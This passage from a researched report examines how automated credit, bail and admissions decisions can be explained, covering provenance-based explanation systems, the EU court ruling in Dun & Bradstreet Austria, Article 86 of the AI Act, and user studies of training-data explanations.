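| Refusal | wasGeneratedBy | Review |
| Review | wasAssociatedWith | Loan officer 112 |
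| Review | used | Application, credit history, credit score, recommendation |
| Recommendation | wasGeneratedBy | Classification |
| Classification | used | Loan features |
| Classification | wasAssociatedWith | Computer |
| Computer | actedOnBehalfOf | Lender |
| Loan features | wasDerivedFrom | Application, credit history, credit score |
| Application | wasAttributedTo | Applicant |
| Credit history | wasAttributedTo | Credit agency |
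| Credit score | wasAttributedTo | FICO (the company that calculates it) |

The record also dates the credit history to 28 June 2019, the credit score to 30 June and the classification to 3 July. It names the trained model that the computer used and the 2019 policy that the officer was supposed to follow.

The record shows that the model put the probability of non-payment at 35.4% and recommended *approval*. Because the figure was between 20% and 50%, the case went to the officer, who refused the loan. An accurate SHAP chart for this applicant could still explain the wrong thing, since it would describe how the model reached a recommendation that the lender didn't follow.

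The refusal is recorded as a human decision with the result "rejected", but the record doesn't include the officer's reasons for disagreeing with the model. The officer is simulated, so there may have been no reason worth recording. A real lender could add a field for reasons, but its contents would depend on the officer.

### From a legal duty to a finished sentence

The researchers wrote a two-part template for each question to turn the record into readable text. The first part is a query that searches the graph for the relevant items. The second is a sentence with gaps, which software fills with what the query finds.

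One question is whether a person took part in the decision, which matters legally because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. At the workshops, the experts wrote a sample answer for a case like application 48, in which a person did take part. The answer mentions the officer, the recommendation and the other information the officer used, so the record must contain all of these and the links between them. The record also needs labels that distinguish human decisions from automated ones, and people from software.

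The query can then start from the decision, find the activity that produced it, and retrieve the person responsible and the entities the activity used. In the sample answer, a credit officer (staff/112) reviewed the recommendation and relied on it together with the application, a credit reference and a credit score, so the decision was not fully automated. Each item has an identifier that a real website could link to further information.

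If a lender skipped the review, its record would contain no human-led activity, and the answer would change. But the answer would be the same whether the officer spent an hour on the file or clicked "reject" without opening it. According to the record, the whole assessment of application 48, including the review, took less than half a second. This is only because the demonstrator simulates the officer. In a real bank, it would be strong evidence that nobody had read the application, but the finished sentence leaves out the times.

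Huynh and colleagues list how to tell from a record whether human involvement was meaningful as an open problem, and it is also a practical one. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* describes an ICO report on recruitment, which found that many organisations claimed to have human review but that it was often inconsistent or superficial. A time stamp can show that a review was too quick to have been careful, though it can't prove that a longer one was.

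### Explainability-by-Design

The researchers continued the work in a project called PLEAD, short for Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions. Its method, *Explainability-by-Design*, takes its name from "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build in privacy from the start. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) divides the method into three phases. Legal or business experts first specify the explanations an organisation needs. Engineers then build them, and finally the people concerned check whether they are suitable.

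The paper is mostly about the engineering, which has four tasks:

1. Decide which data, activities and agents the system must record, and how they connect.
2. Write the queries that find the necessary items in a record.
3. Write the sentence plans, with gaps for the results.
4. Set up a separate program, the Explanation Assistant, that receives data from the main system and returns explanations on request.

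Because the Assistant is separate, a lender can change its explanations without changing the software that makes decisions. It can also adapt the same sentence plan to different readers, so an applicant might see "your credit score" while the bank's staff see "their credit score". The researchers preferred fixed sentence plans to generative AI because explanations required by law must not mislead, and a language model may produce false statements.

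They tried the method on two cases developed with a credit reference agency and a local education authority. One was a bank's refusal of a credit card. The other was the allocation of school places in the UK, where over a million parents apply each year and many who miss their first choice call the authority to ask why. Neither partner could share real personal data, so the researchers simulated both systems and used data about fictitious people.

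Each school ranks applicants by its own criteria, so a record of those criteria and the child's circumstances could come close to fully explaining how it ranked the child. A record may explain less about a credit score, because it may not contain the calculation that produced the score.

The evaluation measured how much work the engineering took:

| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations required | 7 | 4 |
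| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Engineers' time | 29.6 days | 3.2 days |
| Time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit card case took longer partly because the team was still building the Explanation Assistant. Huynh and colleagues therefore consider the school figure more typical, and they expect better tools to lower it. But that would be a poor basis for budgeting a real project, because the engineers were three of the paper's authors, who knew the method better than anyone else. They estimated the time afterwards, from the dates of the first and last changes to their files and the share of their working week they spent on the project. The figures also exclude the legal analysis and the work of connecting the Assistant to a live system, which could easily be the largest part in a bank with old software.

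Even under these conditions, the engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times. Sometimes the query for a sentence hadn't retrieved the data it needed, and sometimes the record didn't contain that data at all. In a simulation, engineers can add the missing field and run the decision again, but a lender that discovers the gap after refusing somebody may have no way to fill it.

### What a record can and can't explain

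*Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions*, a set of slides by Moreau, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, includes a full record from the credit card case. The system automatically refused the fictitious applicant, Joyce Patel, whose credit score was 657 when the threshold was 739. The recorded reason was a low credit score. The record also includes two missed payments and one late payment, all on the same card.

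If the missed payments belonged to another person, this record would help an investigator find out how the mistake happened. It shows which organisation supplied each item, and it has a separate entry for the name, date of birth and addresses that the system used to search for Patel's credit history. The investigator could compare those details with the file the search returned.

The record can't establish that the file is wrong. It would store a false missed payment the same way as a true one, so somebody who knows the facts has to notice the error. Patel's record contains an error in a phone company's entry linking her current address to a previous one. The date of first confirmation is June 2021, five months after the date of last confirmation, January 2021. The data are invented and the dates don't affect anything, but a person who reads the whole record can spot the problem, while a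 person who gets only a few generated sentences probably can't.

The sentences can also claim more than the record supports. In one example from Huynh and colleagues, the finished sentence states that an applicant's salary and a late payment affected their credit score. The query behind it starts from the decision, follows the *wasDerivedFrom* links back through any number of steps, and collects every entity labelled "credit record". On Patel's record it would return the three payment problems. The query does not test whether any of them changed the score, so the sentence would be the same even if the model gave late payments a weight of zero.

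The sample sentence also lists a salary and a late payment without indicating which of them helped. A reader would naturally assume that both counted against the applicant. People drew the same kind of unsupported conclusion from the explanations of Alex's score. The wording "The lender considered these records" would be less informative but accurate.

The earlier paper had already recognised that a record shows only that the system passed certain data to the model, which Huynh and colleagues call "syntactic usage". To find out whether the data made a difference, one has to examine the model, which their demonstrator leaves as a black box. On the question about ignored data, the record can prove that a field never reached the model, and so had no direct influence, but it can't prove that a field which did reach the model affected the decision.

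One solution is to combine the two approaches. Huynh and colleagues suggest running a tool such as SHAP or LIME on each decision and storing the result in the record, so that a query could select only the data that actually influenced the decision. They also suggest storing simulated decisions with changed inputs, which the Assistant could use to write counterfactuals. The pilots included neither step, but the method allows both.

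With these additions, a lender could explain how much a missed payment counted, but not why missed payments have that weight in the model. The demonstrator records the creation of the model as an activity, so an investigator could find out which data went into it. At the invented bank whose formula came from crisis-year loans, the investigator might then suspect that those loans explain the weight. To confirm this, the investigator would still have to refit the formula on other loans and compare the weights.

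### Whether people understand the explanations

There is little evidence on this. The loan project left user testing for later, and the Explainability-by-Design paper treats it as a separate phase. According to a footnote, the researchers showed their explanations to eight people at the credit reference agency and four on a school admissions team, who were overwhelmingly positive about their usefulness. These people might have to give such explanations themselves. The paper doesn't report the views of refused applicants or disappointed parents, and people can find an explanation useful but still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

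*Understanding Provenance* (2026) more directly tested detailed provenance explanations of AI predictions about tax compliance. Twenty-five experts each assessed five cases. The explanations showed the chain of evidence behind a prediction, the weight of each piece, the uncertainty, and a credibility score for each source. On a five-point scale, understanding averaged 3.34 and trust averaged 3.38. The abstract describes the understanding as "moderate to strong", which is generous for a score so near the midpoint.

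The study also concludes that people relied on the system appropriately, because they accepted 80% of the confident, correct predictions but only 72–80% of the borderline and mixed ones. With 25 people per case, the gap between 72% and 80% is two people, which could easily be chance. Acceptance rates also can't show appropriate reliance unless we know how often people accepted wrong predictions. Understanding and trust were correlated (r = 0.394), but the same correlation would appear if trusting the system made people feel they understood it.

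The abstract mentions no comparison group, so readers can't tell whether the experts would have understood less with a plain prediction or a SHAP chart. The explanations also included the weight of each piece of evidence, which made them partly feature attributions, so any benefit might have come from the weights rather than the chain of sources. The study comes from Epalea, whose name is also on the accompanying software, so it isn't an independent test.

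A better test would give refused applicants a record with an error, such as someone else's missed payment or a review that took half a second, and measure how many find it. It would compare people who get the generated sentences with people who get a counterfactual or an ordinary refusal letter. Provenance explanations are supposed to help people find such errors, and the demonstrator already has most of the parts needed for this test.

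### What the records cost

Engineers must adapt the lender's software to log each step with the right labels. If a label is missing, the query that depends on it finds nothing and the system can't produce that explanation. Any later change to the decision process may require changes to the records, the queries and the sentences. A lender that handles thousands of similar decisions can spread the cost of this work across them, and may save money on enquiries, as the education authority hoped. An organisation that makes a few unusual decisions a year would probably spend less by having a person write the explanations.

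Privacy is a harder problem. Patel's record contains her name, date of birth, email address, phone number, job, income, current and previous addresses, and credit card balance. Much of this is needed to reveal a mix-up between two people. But the lender therefore keeps a detailed file on everyone it assesses, including people it turned away, for as long as they might ask for an explanation. The records also track staff. The demonstrator's answer identifies officer 112, whereas the ICO advises that an organisation can direct people to the team responsible for reviews without identifying an individual.

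Finally, the lender controls the evidence. It decides what to log, which labels to use and which questions applicants can ask. An activity counts as human-led because somebody at the lender labelled it that way. If the record contains no review, the applicant can't tell whether none took place or the software failed to log it.

How much this matters depends on who uses the explanation. In *The dual function of explanations*, Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues describe explanations as "detective controls", meaning checks that detect problems while a process is running. These can be internal, helping a lender find its own mistakes, or external, helping applicants decide whether to exercise their rights. A lender has good reason to keep honest records for finding its own mistakes, but when it explains a decision to an applicant, it is producing evidence that may be used against it.

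An applicant can check the credit history in the lender's record by comparing it with a copy from the credit agency. The applicant can't check the officer's review this way, because nobody outside the lender has a second copy of it.

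## The European court ruling on a refused phone contract

An applicant who doubts a lender's explanation may have to go to court to get a better one. In the European Union, such a claim usually rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what kind of explanation the GDPR entitles people to. The case began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

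### A good score and a refusal

A phone company in Austria refused the contract because the customer, whom the court papers call CK, was not creditworthy according to an automated assessment. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit assessments to other businesses. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the GDPR. D&B went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

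D&B had disclosed a score to CK and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't explain how the score came about. That decision became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, decided that D&B had done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's administrative court.

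There were also clear signs that the information was wrong. It showed that CK had very good credit, yet the operator had refused her a contract on the grounds that she couldn't afford €10 a month. D&B seems to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. A clearer chart of the calculation it explained wouldn't have helped. A counterfactual based on that calculation wouldn't have helped either, because a person with very good credit has nothing to improve.

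The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data count the same. To check that all this was true, she would also need other people's scores from the same period, calculated by the same rule. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much. (A national court can ask the CJEU to interpret EU law, but it still decides the case itself.)

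D&B had only supplied a score, while the operator had made the decision. But the Court had already held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides on a contract. Without that ruling, D&B could have replied that it had decided nothing, and the operator could have replied that it didn't know the formula.

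### The dispute over a right to explanation

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, it generally lets people give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's introduction. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own, and legislators had dropped this right from the binding text.

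In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR entitled people to much less explanation than many assumed. An explanation of *system functionality* covers how a system works in general, such as the criteria it uses, while an explanation of a *specific decision* covers the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. At the invented bank, the first would be that scores rise with income and fall with missed payments. The second would be that this applicant scored 4, mostly because of one missed payment.

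They held that Article 15 gives a right only to the first, partly because the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14. Those articles cover what organisations must tell people about the data they collect, and at that stage there may be no decision to explain yet.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction, since anyone who fully understands a system can use that knowledge and an applicant's data to work out why the applicant got a particular result. This is true of the loan formula. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that explanation is probably the wrong remedy, because people with a grievance about their data tend to want action instead.

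Before the CJEU rules on a case, an adviser called an Advocate General may give it a non-binding opinion. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) cited all of these scholars and followed Selbst and Powles in judging information by what a person can do with it. The CJEU took the same approach. It held that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of its result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had separated these two kinds of explanation, and people can now demand both. The Court also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording, but didn't treat this as a reason to limit the right.

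### What D&B has to explain

The Court reached its answer partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" or "relevant" in some languages and to "important" in others, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles. D&B must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach her result.

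The word "actually" matters for CK because D&B can't satisfy the law by describing an equal weighting that it didn't use. If the Vienna court finds that the real profile differed from the one D&B described, D&B must explain how it arrived at the real one.

The expert had thought that CK needed the formula. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't refuse to explain anything just because its system is complex. Richard de la Tour would still let companies disclose their algorithms voluntarily if they also explain them. The loan formula, which fits on one line, might need only a sentence of explanation, but few real credit scores are that simple.

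Without the formula, CK can't recalculate the score from her own data to see whether it matches. With only a plain-language account, she mostly has to trust D&B. Richard de la Tour wanted the information to be complete enough for her to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result, but the Court's answer doesn't include that test.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court *could* accept information about how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, cites their paper and calls this a good method. Wachter and Mittelstadt helped to design this way of honouring a right to explanations of specific decisions,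 though they were among the scholars who had denied that the right existed.

The suggestion is optional, though, and a single counterfactual would probably not meet the Court's other requirements. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Someone advised to stay another year at the same address, for example, wouldn't learn that the bank looked at missed payments.

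### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't permit such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

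This lets somebody outside the company compare its explanation with the actual calculation. But the Vienna court pointed out that CK herself might never see the details and so might be unable to challenge them. Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts of this kind, because an explanation that leaves out the algorithm will seldom reveal a secret.

The process is also slow. CK won her case in October 2019. When the CJEU ruled more than five years later, the Vienna court still had to decide what D&B must tell her.

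### Where the numbers in the formula came from

The Vienna court had asked about several specific items that CK might need. The CJEU didn't go through them one by one, but its general answer covers some of them:

| Item | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The data that went into the rating | CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used |
| The parameters and their influence on the rating | A complex formula isn't enough; showing the effect of changes in her data may be |
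| The origin of the parameters or input variables | No mention |
| Why she got this rating | D&B must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied |
| The profile categories and what each one implies | No mention |

The ruling clearly requires an output explanation. It also requires some decision provenance, because people must learn which of their data the company used. Other parts of Article 15 entitle them to a copy of the data and any available information about its source. The loan applicant with a stranger's missed payment on file could find the mistake this way and have the bank correct it. The CJEU specified that checking the accuracy of personal data falls under this general right of access, not under the right to an explanation.

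Richard de la Tour wrote that people need to know the "context" of an automated decision, by which he meant the method and criteria that make the result understandable. This is much narrower than the context of use, so CK wouldn't learn from D&B why the operator wanted a credit check for a €10-a-month contract, or what score it would have accepted.

The origin of the parameters is the item closest to training provenance, though the phrase could also refer to the source of CK's own data. The more natural reading of the ruling is that the invented bank must reveal how much the missed payment counted but not where the weight came from. The Court was referring to the procedure for using the person's own data, and the bank had fitted its formula to other people's loans before the applicant applied. An applicant could still argue that the ruling covers the weight's origin, because the Court interpreted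 Article 15 as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, and the most relevant fact about the weight of −3 is that it came from loans made in a financial crisis.

The EU's national data protection authorities go further in their guidelines on automated decisions, which the CJEU cites on other points. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that these guidelines recommend telling people how a company built any profile it used, including the statistics behind it, and why the profile is relevant. The British guidance likewise covers the source of training data. Both are recommendations, and the ruling doesn't make them legal duties.

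### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people another right to an explanation. They can ask the *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, to explain a decision that it based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness.

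Article 86 requires the deployer to explain what role the system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision's main elements were. A feature attribution doesn't describe that role. For application 48, the explanation would have to include that the loan officer saw the model's recommendation and overruled it, though the lender might reply that it hadn't based the decision on the model's output. In a more ordinary case, the applicant would learn whether the score determined the decision or was one of several considerations. Article 86 therefore adds some decision provenance and context of use to an output explanation, but it doesn't mention training.

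The two laws also apply to different decisions. CK could use the GDPR because D&B's scoring was fully automated, but the GDPR right to an explanation may not apply if a lender's staff genuinely make the decisions. Article 86 also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR. CDBF suggests that the CJEU's ruling could help determine what an explanation under Article 86 must contain.

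Applicants may have to wait for this right. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to credit scoring and the other uses in the annex. It is less clear whether the amendment also postponed Article 86. That article is outside the chapter that contains those duties and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so an applicant could argue that the right already exists. But December 2027 is the safer date to plan for, because until the postponed duties apply, the Act doesn't oblige a lender to keep the system's logs, and the lender may have little to base its answer on.

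### Legal experts on SHAP and counterfactuals

Neither law prescribes a technique. State and colleagues asked legal experts about the standard techniques, using the example of a fictional bank that decides credit applications automatically. Nine academics and practitioners who work on AI and law filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts saw SHAP values and *contrastive* explanations, which point to similar applications with a different result.

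The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers couldn't conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgments of compliance depended largely on whether an applicant could use the explanation to exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. The researchers also discuss how a lender and an applicant may want different things from an explanation, and they list intellectual property as an area for further legal work.

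Nine people chosen for their expertise aren't a representative sample of European lawyers. The researchers also started from a demanding view of the law, in which a lender must let people understand the reasons, logic and "normative basis" of a decision. But the experts' main criterion is also the CJEU's, since the Court held that the explanation is meant to help people give their view and contest the result. A lender that reads the Court's suggestion about changed data as permission to send only a counterfactual is therefore taking a legal risk.

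### Explaining a score and justifying it

An applicant may accept a lender's explanation and still object that the lender had no right to decide that way. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the right to explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. In Górski's view, only this broad interpretation protects people's rights in practice.

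The Vienna expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might go into a score. Suppose a SHAP chart accurately shows that being a woman lowered an applicant's score by 4 points. The chart would be sound as a technical explanation, but EU equality law may well forbid the decision. A lender that had to justify the score would need to explain why the law allows it to count sex at all, and it might be unable to.

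The ruling gives some support to Górski's view. The CJEU repeated that the right of access should let people check that a company processes their data lawfully, as well as that the data are correct. But it required the explanation to cover only the procedure and principles. A practical objection is that the lender would be writing a legal argument in its own defence, which most applicants would find even harder to assess than a chart. A regulator or a judge could assess it, but only after someone had complained.

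If courts adopted this interpretation, they would probably consider training provenance as well. Recital 71 calls for appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures in profiling. The invented bank can explain that a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points without knowing why. To justify the 3 points, it would need evidence that missed payments predict default that strongly among today's applicants, and its only evidence comes from loans made during a financial crisis.

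## Showing users the training data behind bail and admissions systems

A bank that fitted its formula to loans from a financial crisis could tell applicants which years the loans came from. Anik and Bunt's *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021) is the most direct test of whether such information helps ordinary people. The researchers described the training data of four AI systems to potential users and asked how much they trusted each system. A data-centric explanation describes the data behind the model, not the individual decision, so everyone who uses the system gets the same explanation.

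### Datasheets for datasets

Anik and Bunt adapted their explanations from a document meant for developers. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. They also state what period the data come from, so the invented bank would have to disclose that its data date from the crisis years. The idea is still current in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

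Gebru and colleagues want people to write each datasheet by hand, because answering its questions may make them reconsider their choices while they can still change them. They also point out that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so readers have to trust whoever filled it in.

Anik and Bunt's version for ordinary users has five categories: *collection* (such as the number of examples and who labelled them), *demographics* (charts of gender, race and so on), *recommended usage*, *potential issues* and *general information*. Each category opens into a list of questions and answers.

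The researchers first showed a prototype to 17 people in interviews. All 17 wanted to know more about training data, and 16 thought the explanations could affect their trust in a system. Nine hadn't known that machine learning can have fairness problems. One of them reasoned that computers are accurate and so must be fair.

One of the two machine-learning experts in the group worried that listing a dataset's issues would make people complain whether or not the system was fair. An organisation with the same worry would have a reason to leave the issues out. After the interviews, Anik and Bunt added detail to the answers and dropped three topics that participants had understood but not found useful, namely who created the dataset, who funded it and how it is maintained. Those topics would be more useful to someone trying to work out who is responsible for a bad system.

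### Two systems with flawed data and two with balanced data

The second study had 27 participants. Nine had some experience with machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering but none with machine learning, and ten had neither. Each looked at all four systems in a random order.

One system estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending and recommended a bail decision, and another recognised facial expressions. The explanations for these two contained obvious warning signs, including small samples, an uneven mix of people and known problems with the data. The other two systems assessed university applications and identified speakers from recordings, and their data were fairly balanced. Anik and Bunt based the explanations on real datasets but changed or invented details where necessary. These are the median ratings:

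| Measure | Scale | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation gave an idea of the data | 1–7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first four differences are statistically significant but not large. People became more cautious about the two systems but didn't reject them. Even with flawed data, median trust and fairness were slightly above the middle of their scales (24 and 16).

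Expertise made no significant difference to any of the ratings, but with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Four of the nine experts thought the explanations would better suit people with machine-learning knowledge, but the non-experts said the explanations were easy to follow, apart from one who had trouble with the English.

In interviews afterwards, 18 participants called the demographic information the most influential part. One expert said that if only 1% of the people in the data were Indian, a rejected applicant from India might suspect that the model hadn't learned enough about students like them. Five participants trusted the systems more just because somebody had provided an explanation, which is a poor reason if the explanation describes bad data.

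Most participants (21 of 27) said the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. Six said the explanations weren't enough. Three of these six, all experts, wanted to know how the system reached its decisions and which factors affected them. The other three couldn't say what was missing.

The three experts had a good point. An applicant who learns that the bank's data came from a crisis still doesn't know that the formula penalises missed payments, or that their file shows one. Without an output explanation, they can't tell whether the crisis data affected their result. In a follow-up position paper, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) suggest combining the two kinds of explanation.

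### Flawed data or a worrying use

We can't tell whether people trusted the bail and facial-expression systems less because of their data, since those two systems always came with flawed data. People may be wary of software that helps decide who goes to jail, however good its data are. Participants also never rated the systems without an explanation, so we don't know how much they would have trusted the systems otherwise. Anik and Bunt chose to cover more scenarios instead of including that comparison. They could have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the system's purpose by giving half the participants balanced data for the bail system and flawed data for the admissions system.

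The interviews provide some evidence that the data mattered, since participants mentioned specific flaws as reasons for distrust. But an earlier set of experiments shows how strongly people react to what a system is used for. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) gave people fictional cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or frozen their bank account. They had to drop a scenario about choosing passengers to remove from an overbooked flight, because almost everyone in their lab study found it very unfair. In an online experiment with 325 people, each participant saw only one style of explanation or none. The style rarely affected how just the decisions seemed, and differences between the scenarios obscured any effect it had.

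Ratings also can't show whether people judged the systems correctly. Suppose a university trains an admissions model on 500 men and 500 women with similar grades, of whom it admitted 300 men and 200 women. The model could learn to favour men, but a chart of the applicants' gender would look balanced, and a reader might conclude that the system is fair. The dataset would also meet the requirement of one of Anik and Bunt's experts for equal numbers of men and women.

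Most studies of fairness have this problem. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found that research on fairness judgments relies mainly on people's subjective ratings.

### One unfair prediction and an unfair model

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with the control that Anik and Bunt's study lacks. In *Explaining Models*, they asked 160 online workers in the US to judge a bail system trained on real criminal records from Florida. One version used the raw records, and its formula raised the predicted risk of reoffending for African American defendants. For the other version, the researchers adjusted the records to reduce this bias, which changed the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant judged six predictions from one version, with one of four types of explanation:

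| Type | What it describes | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature counts in the model | Global |
| Demographic | How often people in each category of the training data reoffended or didn't | Global |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's details would change the prediction | Local |
| Case-based | What happened to identical or similar people in the training data | Local |

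People rated the version trained on raw records as less fair. Both versions had the same use, so the use can't explain the difference. But the participants saw explanations of the model's predictions, not a description of how the records were collected, so the result doesn't show that a datasheet alone would have been enough.

The experiment also shows how a biased model can produce few visibly biased decisions. The weight on race affected every African American defendant's score, but it changed the prediction only for people close to the cutoff. Changing the defendant's race alone would have changed the result in 23 of about a thousand test cases. A sensitivity explanation mentions race in those 23 cases and omits it from the rest, even where race had raised the score. An influence explanation includes the weight on race for everyone.

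Dodge and colleagues expected local explanations to be better than global ones at revealing which individual predictions were unfair, and the ratings mostly support this. The gap in perceived fairness between cases where race decided the result and other cases was larger with local explanations. But of the four comparisons between a local and a global type, only sensitivity against influence was clearly significant.

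There is less evidence that global explanations are better than local ones at revealing a biased model. Anik and Bunt cite the experiment as showing that global explanations can help people identify such problems, which was one reason they chose a global format. But Dodge and colleagues report no test showing that global explanations did this better than local ones. The design also favoured local explanations, because race decided the result in two of the six cases each person saw, compared with about 2% of cases in the test data. Someone reading sensitivity explanations in a real court might therefore go through dozens before one mentioned race.

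A few participants questioned the training data, and almost all of them had seen demographic or case-based explanations, the two types that draw on it. One thought that the recorded rate of African Americans who didn't reoffend was too low and that the data might be biased. This is some evidence that showing people information about training data leads them to ask the right question, which is whether the data can be trusted.

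Case-based explanations did badly in both sets of experiments. When Binns and colleagues let 65 people compare four explanations of the same decision, the case-based one tended to make it seem least just. In one example, a driver called Sarah doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance, and the insurer tells her about a similar customer, Claire, who later had an accident. Participants objected to this kind of reasoning because two people with similar records may have very different circumstances. (Claire's similarity to Sarah also doesn't show that her record influenced the model, which is much harder to establish.)

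People will still disagree about what counts as unfair, even when the explanation is clear. A third of the participants in the bail experiment considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and they didn't rate the version trained on raw records as less fair.

### More detail and more trust

Anik and Bunt later studied how people use information about training data. For *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), they asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system. Some read about its data as a story and others as questions and answers. The format affected which points people emphasised and how accurate their criticisms were. Anik's project page, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, adds that people given questions and answers made more precise criticisms but looked only into problems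 they already suspected. That is a drawback for the 2021 prototype, which also used questions and answers, because over half of the people in the first interviews hadn't known about fairness problems at all.

The next study, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), compared short and detailed explanations with the same core content. The detailed version took more mental effort, but the 32 participants preferred it. It also increased their trust, their sense that the system was fair and their feeling of understanding it. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should give users detailed explanations.

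Anik and Bunt (2026) interpret these results more cautiously in a position paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They warn that people may overestimate how well they understand a system after reading a long explanation. Some participants had read only parts of the detailed version. The study checked whether people's criticisms were accurate, but Anik and Bunt consider this a limited measure of understanding, partly because people can draw different, defensible conclusions from the same facts.

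The cautious interpretation is more convincing. Some extra trust may be reasonable, since a longer description leaves fewer open questions, but the added detail doesn't make the system fairer.

Two other experiments support this concern. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether additional detail could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. The most detailed version included charts of a candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. As the title indicates, the extra material led to unjustified support for the model. The profiles were shown with the charts, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the training data.

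*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) measured comprehension, perceived bias and trust separately, using visual explanations of models that assess loan applicants. Comprehension and trust moved in opposite directions. This is desirable when a model is biased, because people who understand it better have more reason to distrust it. Researchers who measure only trust could therefore mistake a worse explanation for a better one.

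Anik and Bunt suggest labeling training-data explanations with a warning that people can use them to assess how well the data cover different groups, but not to verify that an individual prediction is correct or fair. They also want explanations to offer a next step, such as reporting a concern or asking for human oversight. They haven't tested either idea on these explanations, though the Explanation Navigator experiment showed that pointing out limits can reduce mistakes about feature attributions.

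### Whether people notice skewed data

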